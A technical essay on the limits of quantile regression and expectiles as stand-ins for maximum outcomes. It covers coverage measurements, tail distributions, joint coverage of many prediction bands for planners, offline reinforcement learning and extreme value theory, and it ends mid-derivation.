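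| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Examples per input | Linear model | 64-unit network | 512-unit network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime (Community) | 100 | 1,599 | 16 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 44 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 91 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
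| Medical spending, panel 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 101 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Bike rentals | 18 | 8,708 | 484 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |

Close to 90% of outcomes fell at or below the linear models' 90% quantiles, as the theory predicts with so many examples per input. A clear shortfall was expected only on the crime data, where the formula gives 87.5% and the measured value was 88.6%. The networks fell much further short. On the crime data, 37% of outcomes exceeded the large network's 90% quantile.

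Both networks' coverage rises with the number of examples per input, in exactly the order of the table. But this ratio doesn't fully explain coverage, since the large network's coverage differs by more than five points between panels 19 and 21, which have almost the same ratio.

Coverage also depends on capacity, meaning how much of the network training can adjust. Bai and colleagues trained a 512-unit network in which only the last layer could change. Its coverage was between 87.9% and 89.6% on all six datasets, close to that of the linear models. But the number of weights can't simply replace d in the formula. On the crime data, the 64-unit network has about 10,700 weights, almost seven for every example, but its coverage was 76%, well above the 50% limit.

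The relative error in how often outcomes exceed the prediction grows with the quantile level. On the crime data, outcomes exceeded the large network's predictions 2.2 times as often as they should have at the 80% level, 3.7 times as often at 90% and 5.1 times as often at 95%. At the 95% level, one outcome in four was higher than the prediction. Using a higher quantile as a substitute for the maximum raises the bound, but makes the stated probability of exceeding it less trustworthy.

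A large network trained for 1,500 passes can easily fit noise, so a careful user would probably see better coverage than these results show. Lawal and colleagues stopped training early, but their 95% bands still contained only 90% of outcomes on average in familiar conditions. Dewolf and colleagues compared several kinds of band on ten datasets and found that training on the full training set instead of half of it generally gave both better coverage and narrower bands. Before any correction, some of their bands were too narrow and others too wide.

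To rule out a poorly suited model as the explanation, Bai and colleagues reduced the number of examples in one of the medical datasets and replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from an exactly linear model. At ratios d/n of 0.1 and above, the bands from linear quantile regression contained the outcome less often than intended, and the shortfall was about the same with real and artificial outcomes.

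### Newer models, from rainfall to tables of data

Some newer studies predict extreme quantiles without measuring coverage. van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, trained a network to predict rain over the Netherlands for the next hour, with radar maps of the median and the 90% and 95% quantiles. They counted how often each map showed at least 20 millimetres per hour in places where that much rain really fell:

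| Predicted map | Heavy rain detected | Warnings followed by heavy rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| 90% quantile | 28.2% | 14.1% |
| 95% quantile | 37.6% | 11.0% |

The 95% map missed 62% of the heavy rain, but it may still be correct. A correct 95% quantile stays below 20 millimetres wherever the chance of reaching that amount is below 5%, and much of the heavy rain may fall in such places.

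The warnings allow a weak test of the quantiles. If a correct 95% quantile is at least 20 millimetres, the chance of reaching 20 is at least 5%. For a 90% quantile, the minimum is 10%. Heavy rain followed 11% of the 95% map's warnings and 14% of the 90% map's, so both maps pass. Quantiles that are too low could also pass, so the test does not establish coverage.

*Pythia* (2026) presents forecasting models of different sizes, trained on many time series. The 80% band of the smallest, Tiny, covered only about 74.5% to 74.8% of outcomes, depending on the forecast length. The next size, Small, covered 70.6% to 72.2%. The larger model's lower coverage fits the pattern in the six-dataset experiment, though two models are too few to attribute it to size. On one German dataset, neighbouring quantiles were also in the wrong order for 11% to 15% of predictions.

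The errors can be much larger at levels that a model never learned. On a large forecasting benchmark, the 99% quantile from the model in *$t_0$* (2026) covered only 89.3% of outcomes, and 10.9% of outcomes fell below its 1% quantile. The released software returned the outermost quantile the model had learned whenever a user asked for a more extreme one, so the "99% quantile" was roughly a 90% quantile. Adding an exponential tail after training brought the coverage at the two levels to 98.4% and 1.6%, which means outcomes still fell beyond each quantile 60% more often than the nominal 1%. Chronos-2, another forecaster, avoids the extrapolation by learning the 1% and 99% quantiles directly.

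Models for tabular data have done better. Zhao and colleagues tested seven tabular foundation models that predict distributions, together with older methods, on 81 regression datasets. They used at most 10,000 rows from each dataset, half of them for training, and repeated each test on five splits. For bands meant to contain 90% of outcomes, the foundation models' median coverage was generally close to that target without any correction.

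Among the older methods, the bands of RealMLP, an ordinary neural network, were too narrow. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had the widest bands of all but still covered far too few outcomes. Bayesian additive regression trees, which average over many possible trees, covered more than 90% of outcomes, but with much wider bands than the foundation models.

Accuracy was not a reliable guide to coverage. Zhao and colleagues could use a dataset's properties to predict how accurate the foundation models would be on it, but not how well calibrated they would be. Averaging the predictions of several models improved accuracy but did not consistently improve calibration.

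The model by Qu and colleagues, which learned its quantiles with the pinball loss, had some of the best coverage. This loss can therefore produce well-calibrated quantiles, at least after pretraining at the scale they used.

TabPFN, a competing model, predicts probabilities for bins and does not use the pinball loss. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), its uncorrected regions covered between 88.2% and 94.5% of outcomes on nine test problems, below the 95% target. In *Uncertainty-Guided Model Selection for Tabular Foundation Models in Biomolecule Efficacy Prediction* (2025), its reliability curve closely followed the diagonal, a sign of good calibration, on data about siRNA, short RNA molecules that can silence genes. The first result shows that too little coverage can also occur without the pinball loss.

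### Thin data and changed conditions

Zhao and colleagues also used worst-slab coverage to look for regions where coverage was poor despite a good average. A slab is the part of the input space between two parallel planes, and the measure is the coverage in a slab chosen because the model does badly there. Worst-slab coverage was lower than overall coverage for every model. The difference was small for the model by Qu and colleagues and for two others, but larger for RealMLP. Because slabs are simple shapes, a model that does well on this measure can still have poor coverage in a small or irregular region.

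In a severe case from particle physics, the networks in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* learn amplitudes for collisions that produce a Z boson with one or two gluons. Training and validation used 300,000 examples, and testing used 600,000. Collisions with a high combined mass are rare in both sets.

With one gluon, the 68% band's coverage was close to nominal over most of the low-to-moderate mass range. In the high-mass tail, it became erratic and eventually dropped almost to zero. With two gluons, coverage fell below 20% at high masses. These drops barely affected the reliability curves because few collisions lie in the tail.

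When the researchers added 5% random noise to the training values, the band mostly reflected that noise, and coverage in the tail was only about 5 percentage points too low, until the data became too sparse to measure it reliably. The shortfall grew as the noise was reduced. With no added noise, the band had to reflect the network's own error, which is hard to learn where there are few examples.

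The same networks' bands were too wide at low nominal levels. Below a nominal level of about 30%, coverage with one gluon levelled off at around 10%. Random variation in training makes the outputs for two nearly equal quantile levels differ slightly, and the gap between them contains about a tenth of the outcomes. This has little effect on bands between extreme quantiles, which are far apart.

If a band has poor coverage in a rare region, its overall coverage falls when that region becomes more common. If the town's storms double from 20% to 40% of days and nothing else changes, the fixed bound of 3.00 metres still covers every dry day and 75% of storm days, but its overall coverage falls from 95% to 90%. A model with the correct quantile for each kind of evening still covers 95% of days. It would lose this protection if the same readings began to lead to different water levels, as they might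 after the new levee.

Selecting the training data can cause such a change by itself. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon kept only cases in which rain fell on at least half of the map in the last predicted frame. This prevents dry hours from dominating the training, but nobody can apply the filter when making a real forecast, because it depends on future rainfall. A network trained this way is likely to predict quantiles that are too high for ordinary hours, and testing cannot reveal this error because the test data passed the same filter.

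A planning agent changes its own inputs in a similar way. As its policy improves, it reaches states that were rare in its first data, and its simulations may move even further from that data. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, new conditions cut coverage by about half, which indicates how large the loss can be. A region bound has the same error wherever its highest quantile comes from a part of the box with little or no data.

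## The gap between a high quantile and a maximum

The shortfalls measured so far arose in learning, from too few examples, too flexible a network, or unfamiliar inputs. If the network returned the correct 5% and 95% quantiles at every input, the band would have at least its nominal coverage everywhere. It could still leave out the largest and smallest possible outcomes. How far those outcomes lie beyond the band depends on the tails of the distribution, and making the tail above the 95% quantile longer does not change that quantile.

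### Four tails

The table compares four standard distributions. The uniform distribution runs from 0 to 1, the normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the exponential distribution has mean 1. The Pareto distribution starts at 1 and has a tail exponent of 2, so an outcome exceeds y with probability 1/y².

| Distribution | 95% quantile | 99.9% quantile | Ratio | Upper endpoint |
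| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Normal | 1.64 | 3.09 | 1.9 | infinite |
| Exponential | 3.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 | infinite |
| Pareto | 4.5 | 31.6 | 7.1 | infinite |

Four towns could have floods that follow these four shapes, scaled so that the 95% quantile is 1 metre above the riverbank in each. One flood in a thousand would then rise above 1.05 metres in the uniform town and above 7.1 metres in the Pareto town. A safety margin of half a metre above that quantile would be about ten times too large for the uniform town and too small for the other three, and the 95% quantile can't be used to work out which shape a town's floods follow.

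Finance has the same problem with value-at-risk, its name for a high quantile of the loss. *Expected Shortfall* points out that it is easy to invent portfolios with the same value-at-risk but very different risk in their worst cases, and recommends the average of those worst cases instead. For outcomes beyond the 95% quantile, this average is 0.975 for the uniform distribution, 2.1 for the normal, 4.0 for the exponential and 8.9 for the Pareto. The average is still not a maximum, but it does depend on how large the outcomes beyond the quantile are.

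### Why no loss leads to the maximum

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that there is no loss function whose expected value is minimized at the upper endpoint, so the pinball loss cannot be replaced with one that targets the maximum.

Suppose there were such a loss. On evenings that always precede a dry day, the endpoint is 1.40 metres, so predicting 1.40 must have a lower expected loss than predicting 3.40, say by 1 unit. On evenings that always precede a storm, predicting 3.40 must be better, say by 10 units. If a storm follows one evening in a hundred, the expected loss is a weighted average of the two cases, so predicting 1.40 is better by 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 units. But the endpoint is 3.40, because a storm can happen. Other amounts lead to the same contradiction once storms are rare enough.

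The 95% quantile avoids this contradiction because storms on a small share of evenings barely change it. Storms on 1% of evenings raise it from 1.380 to 1.384 metres.

Adding more outputs to the network, even enough for 999 quantiles, doesn't determine the endpoint of the distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of quantities that can be learned by minimizing a loss is enough to determine it.

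Scoring a whole predicted distribution has the same weakness. If a forecast moves a small share λ of its probability from the correct distribution to one with a much longer tail, its expected score gets worse by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount. With λ at one in a million, hardly any test could detect the change, yet the predicted endpoint moves to the end of the longer tail. The bound holds for every score that is lowest on average for the correct distribution, including scores that give extra weight to the tail.

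These results concern training and testing by average loss. They don't rule out estimating a maximum in other ways, such as storing the largest outcome in each leaf of a regression tree or calculating a robot arm's reach from its design.

### An event that happens or doesn't

The gap is clearest when the outcome has only two values, such as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The 95% quantile is then 1 if p is above 5%, and 0 if it is 5% or less. At p = 6%, the band from the 5% to the 95% quantile runs from 0 to 1, so it includes the maximum. At p = 4%, both ends of the band are 0 and it misses the maximum, but it still meets its target of at least 90% coverage because it covers 96% of outcomes.

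If an outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected pinball loss for the 0.95 quantile is a straight line between predictions of 0 and 1, with slope 0.05 − p. It is lowest at 0 when p is below 5% and at 1 when p is above 5%. When p is near 5%, the line is almost flat. At p = 6%, the expected loss is 0.057 for a prediction of 0 and 0.047 for a prediction of 1. Chance can reverse this order in a sample, because a thousand examples contain fewer than 50 ones about 8% of the time, and the fitted quantile is then 0.

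If the rare outcome were 1,000 instead of 1, the 95% quantile at p = 4% would still be 0. Bank regulators ran into this problem with rules based on a 99% value-at-risk. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), the measure did not capture losses with a probability below 1% and so encouraged banks to hold positions with large tail risks. For example, a position that gains 1 with probability 99.2% and loses 200 with probability 0.8% loses money on average, but its 99% value-at-risk is a gain of 1. The revised rules use expected shortfall, the average of the worst cases, for most risks that banks can model.

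The quantile of a sum can also exceed the sum of the quantiles, as Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) explain in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* Suppose a reward of 1 arrives with probability 4% at each of four independent steps. Each step's 95% quantile is 0, so they add up to 0. But the chance of at least one reward is 15%, so the 95% quantile of the total is 1. This affects a planner that builds its upper target by adding up upper bounds on rewards, as bounding-box inference does. The problem does not arise if the outcomes are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normally distributed, because their 95% quantiles then always add up to at least the 95% quantile of the sum.

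### Rare overall, common somewhere

In a learned model, p depends on which inputs the network can tell apart. Suppose that a lock gate near the town jams on half of the evenings with ice on the river and never otherwise, and that there is ice on 2% of evenings. The gate therefore jams on 1% of all evenings. The band depends on how well the network recognizes the ice:

| What the network can distinguish | Chance of a jam within the group | 95% quantile |
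| --- | --- | --- |
| Ice evenings | 50% | 1 on ice evenings, 0 on others |
| Cold evenings (15% of all, including every ice evening) | 6.7% | 1 on cold evenings, 0 on others |
| Nothing | 1% | 0 on every evening |

Recognizing cold evenings is enough to capture the event, although the band is then too wide on cold evenings without ice. In general, the network has to narrow the risky evenings down to less than a fifth of all evenings. If it can't, the band excludes the event, and a test of average coverage would not detect the problem, because the band from 0 to 0 contains 99% of outcomes.

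A poor fit usually widens the band, but it raises the 95% quantile only if more than 5% of outcomes would otherwise lie above the prediction. The jams make up 1% of outcomes, so they can all lie above it without raising it. An agent in Go-Right can fail to track the prize lights for the same reason.

How much this matters to a planner depends on why the event is rare. If a jam has a 1% chance of happening every evening and changes the target by D, it shifts the average target by 0.01 D, which a correct average prediction already includes. If jams happen only on icy evenings, a network that can't recognize ice still predicts a shift of 0.01 D, but the true average shift on those evenings is 0.5 D. The target is wrong by 0.49 D, and a band of zero width gives the planner no reason to distrust it.

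### How misses accumulate

A planner relies on many bands at once. In the ten-light version of Go-Right, Talvitie and colleagues used 13 models and simulated up to four steps. If each band has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, all 13 bands contain their outcomes in about 25% of steps (0.9¹³), and all 52 do in about 0.4% of four-step simulations (0.9⁵²).

Even if the misses are not independent, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). According to *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024), if each of H bands misses with probability α, all of them hold with a probability between max(0, 1 − Hα) and 1 − α. For 13 bands that each miss with probability 10%, the sum is 130%, so the lower limit is zero and there is no joint guarantee.

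The true figure depends on how the misses coincide:

| How the misses are related | All 13 bands hold in one step | All 52 hold over four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bands miss together | 90% | 90% |
| Ten variables miss together, otherwise independent | 66% | 19% |
| All independent | 25% | 0.4% |
| Misses avoid each other as far as possible | 0% | 0% |

Variables that share a cause, such as lights that always switch together, move the result towards the top of the table. Time often has a similar effect, because a wrong prediction at one step makes the next one more likely to be wrong. The bands then hold throughout in more simulations, but the misses are concentrated in the rest. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) found this pattern in time series, where bands that ignored dependence over time had low coverage for some entire series.

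Joint coverage, the share of series that stay inside the predicted region at every step, varies widely between methods. *Conformalised Conditional Normalising Flows for Joint Prediction Regions in time series* (2024) tested four methods with a joint target of 90%, on two artificial datasets over 24 steps and on daily Covid cases in the UK over 10 days. The weakest method, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, covered 79%, 43% and 0%. The others covered between 78% and 99%. None of these figures comes from plain quantile bands, but they show how far joint coverage can fall below its target. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) proves long-run coverage at each forecast horizon separately, but not at all horizons together.

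The union bound can also be used to set the miss rate each band needs for a joint guarantee. To keep the chance of any miss among 52 bands below 10%, each band can have a 0.19% chance of missing, so its ends must be roughly the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles. For the Pareto distribution, that raises the upper end from 4.5 to about 32. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) gives similar figures for 95% joint coverage: a 99% quantile of past errors for 5 steps and a 99.75% quantile for 20, which often makes the bands too wide to be informative.

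If the 52 bands are independent, each needs 99.80% coverage and the union bound gives 99.81%, so the bands are barely wider than necessary. The union bound makes them too wide when their misses are correlated, as *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes for time series.

Loose region bounds help the planner here. If the 52 upper ends are independent, exact 95% quantiles would all hold 7% of the time. If interval arithmetic doubled each bound, they would all hold 97% of the time for normal outcomes, but only 52% of the time for Pareto outcomes. The heavier the tail, the less the same looseness helps. It also can't help at the first simulated step, where interval arithmetic is exact. However, a planner only needs the bands for variables that affect the target to hold, so the 0.4% chance that all the bands hold greatly overstates the problem if most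 variables are irrelevant.

Misses also accumulate over repeated draws at a single input. As with the hundred storm days, the largest of 100 independent draws stays below the 95% quantile only about 0.6% of the time, and with 14 draws at least one exceedance is already more likely than not. The median of the largest of 100 draws is the 99.3% quantile. This is 2.5 for the normal distribution and 12 for the Pareto, compared with 95% quantiles of 1.6 and 4.5.

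### Choosing a quantile on purpose

Even so, a maximum is often the worse choice. For more than 75 years, American dam builders designed dams whose failure would endanger people for the "probable maximum precipitation", defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a given place. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that real storms had exceeded the estimates. It recommended redefining the term as the depth that rain has an extremely low probability of exceeding in any one year.

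This replaces a maximum with a quantile and makes explicit the remaining risk, which nobody had to discuss under the old definition. If every high-hazard dam in the country had a yearly exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, about two of the more than 16,000 dams would face catastrophic failure each year. The committee thought the public would probably not accept that rate.

A quantile is also finite. The true range of a normally distributed outcome is infinite at every input, so a planner that used this range to weight its simulated targets would give them all a weight of zero and never use its model.

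Estimated maximums are finite, but they grow with the amount of data. For the Pareto distribution, the largest outcome is typically around 12 in 100 draws and around 120 in 10,000, while the 95% quantile stays at 4.5. A tree that stores extremes would therefore assign a wider range to a situation that is common in its data than to an otherwise identical one that is rare, although a planner needs the wider range for the rare one.

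Bad data points also distort a quantile less than a maximum or a tail average. Suppose a faulty sensor adds one reading of 100 metres to a thousand storm-day records. The maximum jumps from 3.40 to 100 metres and the average of the top 5% rises by about 1.9 metres, but the 95% quantile moves by about 2 millimetres. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) counts this robustness as an advantage of value-at-risk over expected shortfall. Emmer and colleagues reply that large losses in finance and insurance are usually real, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. Whether the quantile's insensitivity is a strength therefore depends on whether the extreme readings are errors or real events.

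This stability also fails where the distribution has a gap at the chosen level, as in the two-valued case with p near 5%. Optimization can create such gaps. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, studied investors who choose positions to minimize a quantile of their loss. The best solution leaves the most expensive 5% of cases unprotected, so the loss might be 2 in most cases and 100 in exactly 5% of them. If the true share is 5.1%, the 95% quantile is 100 instead of 2. An agent that chose actions to minimize a predicted quantile of its loss could fail in the same way. Bounding-box inference is less vulnerable because it uses quantiles only to weight its targets.

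The last argument for quantiles is that a planner may only need to rank situations by uncertainty, without knowing the maximum. If the outcome distribution has the same shape everywhere and differs only in spread, the width of the quantile band ranks situations correctly, and the temperature T can compensate for any constant factor between that width and the width of a wider range.

The ranking can fail when the distributions have different shapes. A normal outcome has a 95% quantile of 1.6, and a Pareto outcome scaled down by a factor of three has one of 1.5, so the Pareto outcome looks slightly safer. But its 99.9% quantile is 10.5, compared with 3.1 for the normal outcome. The ranking is even worse for an event with a probability of 4%. The band has zero width, so the planner ranks that situation among the most predictable, however serious the event's consequences.

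## Pushing the quantile level towards one

A 95% quantile leaves out an event with a probability of 4%, and a 99% quantile includes it. In Go-Right, the agent wins on about 1.5% of all steps, so the 99% quantile would include the prize even for a network that can't tell the moment of arrival from other steps. As τ approaches one, the correct quantile rises to the upper endpoint of the distribution, or without limit if there is none. Training at 0.99 or 0.999 can therefore bring the estimate closer to the maximum, as long as the records contain enough outcomes above the quantile. Once τ is too high for that, minimizing the loss gives the largest recorded outcome at every higher level, and any estimate beyond it depends on an assumption about the tail.

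### How many outcomes a high level needs

Of n outcomes at one input, an average of n(1 − τ) lie above the correct quantile. We therefore need 1/(1 − τ) outcomes to expect one above it, which is 20 at τ = 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Even with that many, the chance that none lies above the quantile is more than a third.

A single exceedance gives only a rough estimate of the quantile. If the expected number of exceedances is k, the actual number typically differs from it by about √k, so estimating the exceedance rate to within 10% requires about 100 exceedances. The table gives the number of daily records this requires for the river town, where one day in five has a storm.

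| Quantile level | Storm days per exceedance | Records for one exceedance | Records for 100 exceedances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.3 years | 27 years |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.4 years | 137 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14 years | 1,370 years |

The river is an easy case because it has only two kinds of evening. When inputs vary continuously, hardly any two records have the same inputs, so the network has to learn from similar ones. Suppose a record is similar to a given evening if it falls in a window around that evening covering a tenth of each input's range. With two evenly spread inputs, one record in a hundred is similar, so we need 100,000 records to expect one similar record above the quantile at τ = 0.999. With six inputs, we need a billion.

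A network needs fewer exceedances if the high quantile depends on the inputs in a simple way. If it always lies a fixed distance above the median, for example, exceedances from anywhere in the data help to estimate it for all inputs. But checking such a pattern at the 99.9% level also takes exceedances at that level. The tabular model by Qu and colleagues predicts 99.9% quantiles even for tables with a few hundred rows. It must get them largely from regularities in its artificial training tables, since the table itself may contain no exceedances.

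### Above 1 − 1/n, the answer is the largest record

Take n outcomes at one input and place the prediction between the largest and the second largest. Raising it by one unit adds 1 − τ to the loss for each of the n − 1 outcomes below and removes τ for the one above, so the total changes by

(n − 1)(1 − τ) − τ = n(1 − τ) − 1.

When a single prediction is fitted to n outcomes, the slope of the average pinball loss between the two largest outcomes is 1 − 1/n − τ. This slope is negative whenever τ is above 1 − 1/n, so the loss keeps falling until the prediction reaches the largest outcome. With the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, every level above 0.8 gives a prediction of 10, so 0.9 and 0.99999 give the same result.

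Richards and Huser (2024), in *Extreme Quantile Regression with Deep Learning*, show the consequences in a simulation. They drew 1,000 outcomes from each of four distributions, estimated quantiles at levels from 0.99 to 0.99999, and repeated this 10,000 times. The estimates were reasonable up to τ = 0.999, which is 1 − 1/n here, and then deteriorated quickly because they stopped rising. Smoother estimators don't help much, since they are averages of recorded outcomes and can't exceed the largest one. The exact values for two of the four distributions show the size of the error:

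| Distribution | Average largest of 1,000 draws | True 99.9% quantile | True 99.999% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Fréchet with shape 3 (heavy tail) | 13.5 | 10.0 | 46.4 |

A quantile trained at a level too close to one for the amount of data is no safer than the maximum stored in a regression tree's leaf. With 200 storm days, a quantile trained at 0.999 is exceeded about 0.5% of the time, five times the stated 0.1%. Conformal calibration has the same limit because it also relies on the ranks of recorded values.

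A network trained on many different inputs has a similar limit. If n(1 − τ) is below one for the whole training set, the best fit leaves no training outcome above the predicted surface, and the loss is then 1 − τ times the total height of the surface above the data. Training on 5,000 records therefore has the same best fit at 0.9999 and at 0.99999, the surface with the lowest average height that stays on or above every record. A stiff model's surface rests on the highest points. A very flexible network's surface sinks until it passes through every record, so it gives no margin.

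Training usually stops well before reaching either result. At τ = 0.9999, an outcome above the prediction pushes it up 9,999 times as hard as an outcome below pushes it down. A prediction that starts too high, or jumps after one exceedance, therefore comes down very slowly. The final prediction depends on the learning rate and the stopping time as much as on the data, and it can be too high or too low.

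*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Victor Chernozhukov, 2005) develops a theory of such cases for linear models. The quantile level rises as the data grow, and the behaviour of the estimate depends on the expected number of exceedances. If that number grows without limit, the level is "intermediate". The distribution of the estimate's errors then approaches a bell curve, and the usual statistical inference works, with a variance that depends on the tail. If the number settles at a finite value, the level is "extreme". The estimate then depends on the positions of the few highest outcomes, and the distribution of its errors doesn't approach a bell curve however many records there are.

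Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, use the same distinction and conclude that ordinary quantile regression performs badly at extreme levels. Whether a given τ is extreme depends on how much data is available. Ordinary quantile regression can estimate the 0.999 level reliably with ten million similar records but not with 500.

### Expectiles as estimates of the maximum

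The pinball loss ignores how far an exceedance goes. Expectile regression takes the distance into account by squaring the errors before weighting them. Write ν for the expectile level, since τ stands for quantile levels. For an outcome y and a prediction m, the loss is

ν · (y − m)² if y ≥ m,

(1 − ν) · (m − y)² if y < m.

At ν = 0.5 the best prediction is the mean. At other levels it satisfies a balance condition, which *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) takes from the original work on expectiles in the 1980s:

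ν · (average excess above m) = (1 − ν) · (average shortfall below m).

Both averages include all outcomes, counting those on the other side of m as zero. An expectile depends on how far outcomes lie from m, whereas a quantile depends only on how many lie on each side. For the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the 0.7 expectile is 5.3. If the largest outcome changes to 100, the expectile rises to 38.4, while the 0.7 quantile stays at 4.

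Expectiles reflect rare events that quantiles can miss. If an outcome is 1 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise, the 95% quantile is 0, but the 0.95 expectile is 0.44. If the rare outcome were 1,000 instead of 1, the expectile would be 442. However small the event's probability, it still affects the expectile.

However, an expectile has no fixed exceedance rate. On storm days the 0.95 expectile is 3.10 metres, and the water rises above it on 19% of those days. Expectiles are also sensitive to bad data. One faulty reading of 100 metres among a thousand storm-day records raises the 0.95 expectile to about 4.4 metres but moves the 95% quantile by 2 millimetres.

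Expectiles became a common substitute for a maximum through offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded experience. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum of its estimates over all actions, including actions that never occur in the records and whose estimated values may be far too high. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid those actions in two steps:

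1. Fit a value V(s) for each state s to the estimates Q(s, a) of the recorded actions, using the expectile loss with ν above 0.5.
2. Fit Q(s, a) to the observed reward plus γ · V(s′), where s′ is the next state, using the ordinary squared error.

"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" proves that the expectile of a bounded quantity tends to its upper endpoint as the level ν approaches one, so the learned value V(s) of a state s tends to the value of the best recorded action. Quantiles could have been used instead, but expectiles worked somewhat better and needed only a small change to the usual squared-error code. On six maze tasks, the agent's scores totalled 378, against 304 for the best earlier method.

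Kostrikov and colleagues used levels far from one, 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for simpler movement tasks. If the values of the recorded actions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 0.9 expectile would be 0.75 and the 0.7 expectile 0.60. These are optimistic averages that only loosely approximate the maximum. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a higher level approximates the maximum better but makes the optimization harder, so they treat the level as a setting to tune.

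Implicit Q-learning is also designed to keep chance out of the maximum. If it applied the expectile loss directly to reward plus next value, a high result might come from a lucky transition, which the agent cannot choose, instead of a good action. A planner that needs a bound on outcomes must include both lucky and unlucky transitions. The success of expectiles in offline learning is therefore evidence about maximums over recorded actions, and tells us much less about the largest outcome chance can produce.

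Several tests in 2026 used higher levels. In *QHyer*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well an expectile recovers the true maximum in a small grid world, where they could calculate it. The share of variance explained, R², rose from 0.781 at ν = 0.5 to 0.995 at ν = 0.99. They warn that a level such as 0.999 may overfit outliers, because the estimate then depends on very few high values. The grid world was an easy test, since the mean (ν = 0.5) already explained 78% of the variance.

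On harder control tasks the best levels were lower:

- Lei and colleagues got their best results between 0.9 and 0.95, and performance fell at more extreme levels. Expectiles did better than quantiles, with less variation between runs, which they attribute to the corner in the pinball loss.
- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, prove the same kind of limit, but found that 0.9 worked best on two robot tasks and that 0.99 made the agent worse.
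- Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. A level above 0.5 had the highest average in 10 of 12 configurations, but 0.99 was brittle on a large maze.

These results measure the agents' success, not how close each expectile came to the maximum. They do suggest that something goes wrong at levels near one, and the theory points to estimation error. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* proves that the mean squared error of an expectile estimated from m outcomes is at most (ν/(1 − ν))²/m times the outcomes' mean squared distance from the true expectile. The last column of the table gives the m at which that factor equals one.

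| Expectile level | Expectile if outcomes are uniform on 0 to 1 | Expectile if 1% of outcomes are 1 and the rest 0 | Outcomes needed for a factor of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 9,801 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.91 | about 1 million |

The last column comes from a worst-case bound, and many distributions need far fewer outcomes. Still, the guarantee is almost useless at the quantile level needed to capture an event with a probability of 1%.

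Lei and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gap to the maximum, assuming that the environment is deterministic and that at least a fixed share of the recorded paths through each situation attains the maximum. If that share is 10%, the bound allows a gap of up to 71% of the full range at ν = 0.9 and 17% at ν = 0.99. The theorem does not cover outcomes that never occur in the records.

Ghanem and Ghogho show that, when transitions are random, an upper expectile at level ν can also overestimate the value of an action by as much as (2ν − 1)/(2(1 − ν)) standard deviations of the target, which is 1.5 standard deviations at ν = 0.8 and 49 at ν = 0.99. In their noisiest test, a level of 0.95 worked best together with a penalty on disagreement between several value networks, which lowered the estimates.

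*GAS* (2026), a paper on safe learning from recorded data, states that the expectile of N samples tends to the largest of them as the level approaches one. Expectiles approach that value smoothly and quantiles reach it in a jump, but neither goes past it.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extrapolating beyond the largest observed value requires an assumption, and extreme value theory supplies the mildest one in common use. Just as averages of many independent numbers tend to follow a bell curve, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold tend to follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the condition for this.

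Choose a threshold u(x) that the data can still determine, such as the quantile at a level τ₀ = 0.95. For y above u(x), the approximation is

P(Y > y | X = x) ≈ (1 − τ₀) · [1 + ξ(x) · (y − u(x)) / σ(x)]^(−1/ξ(x)).

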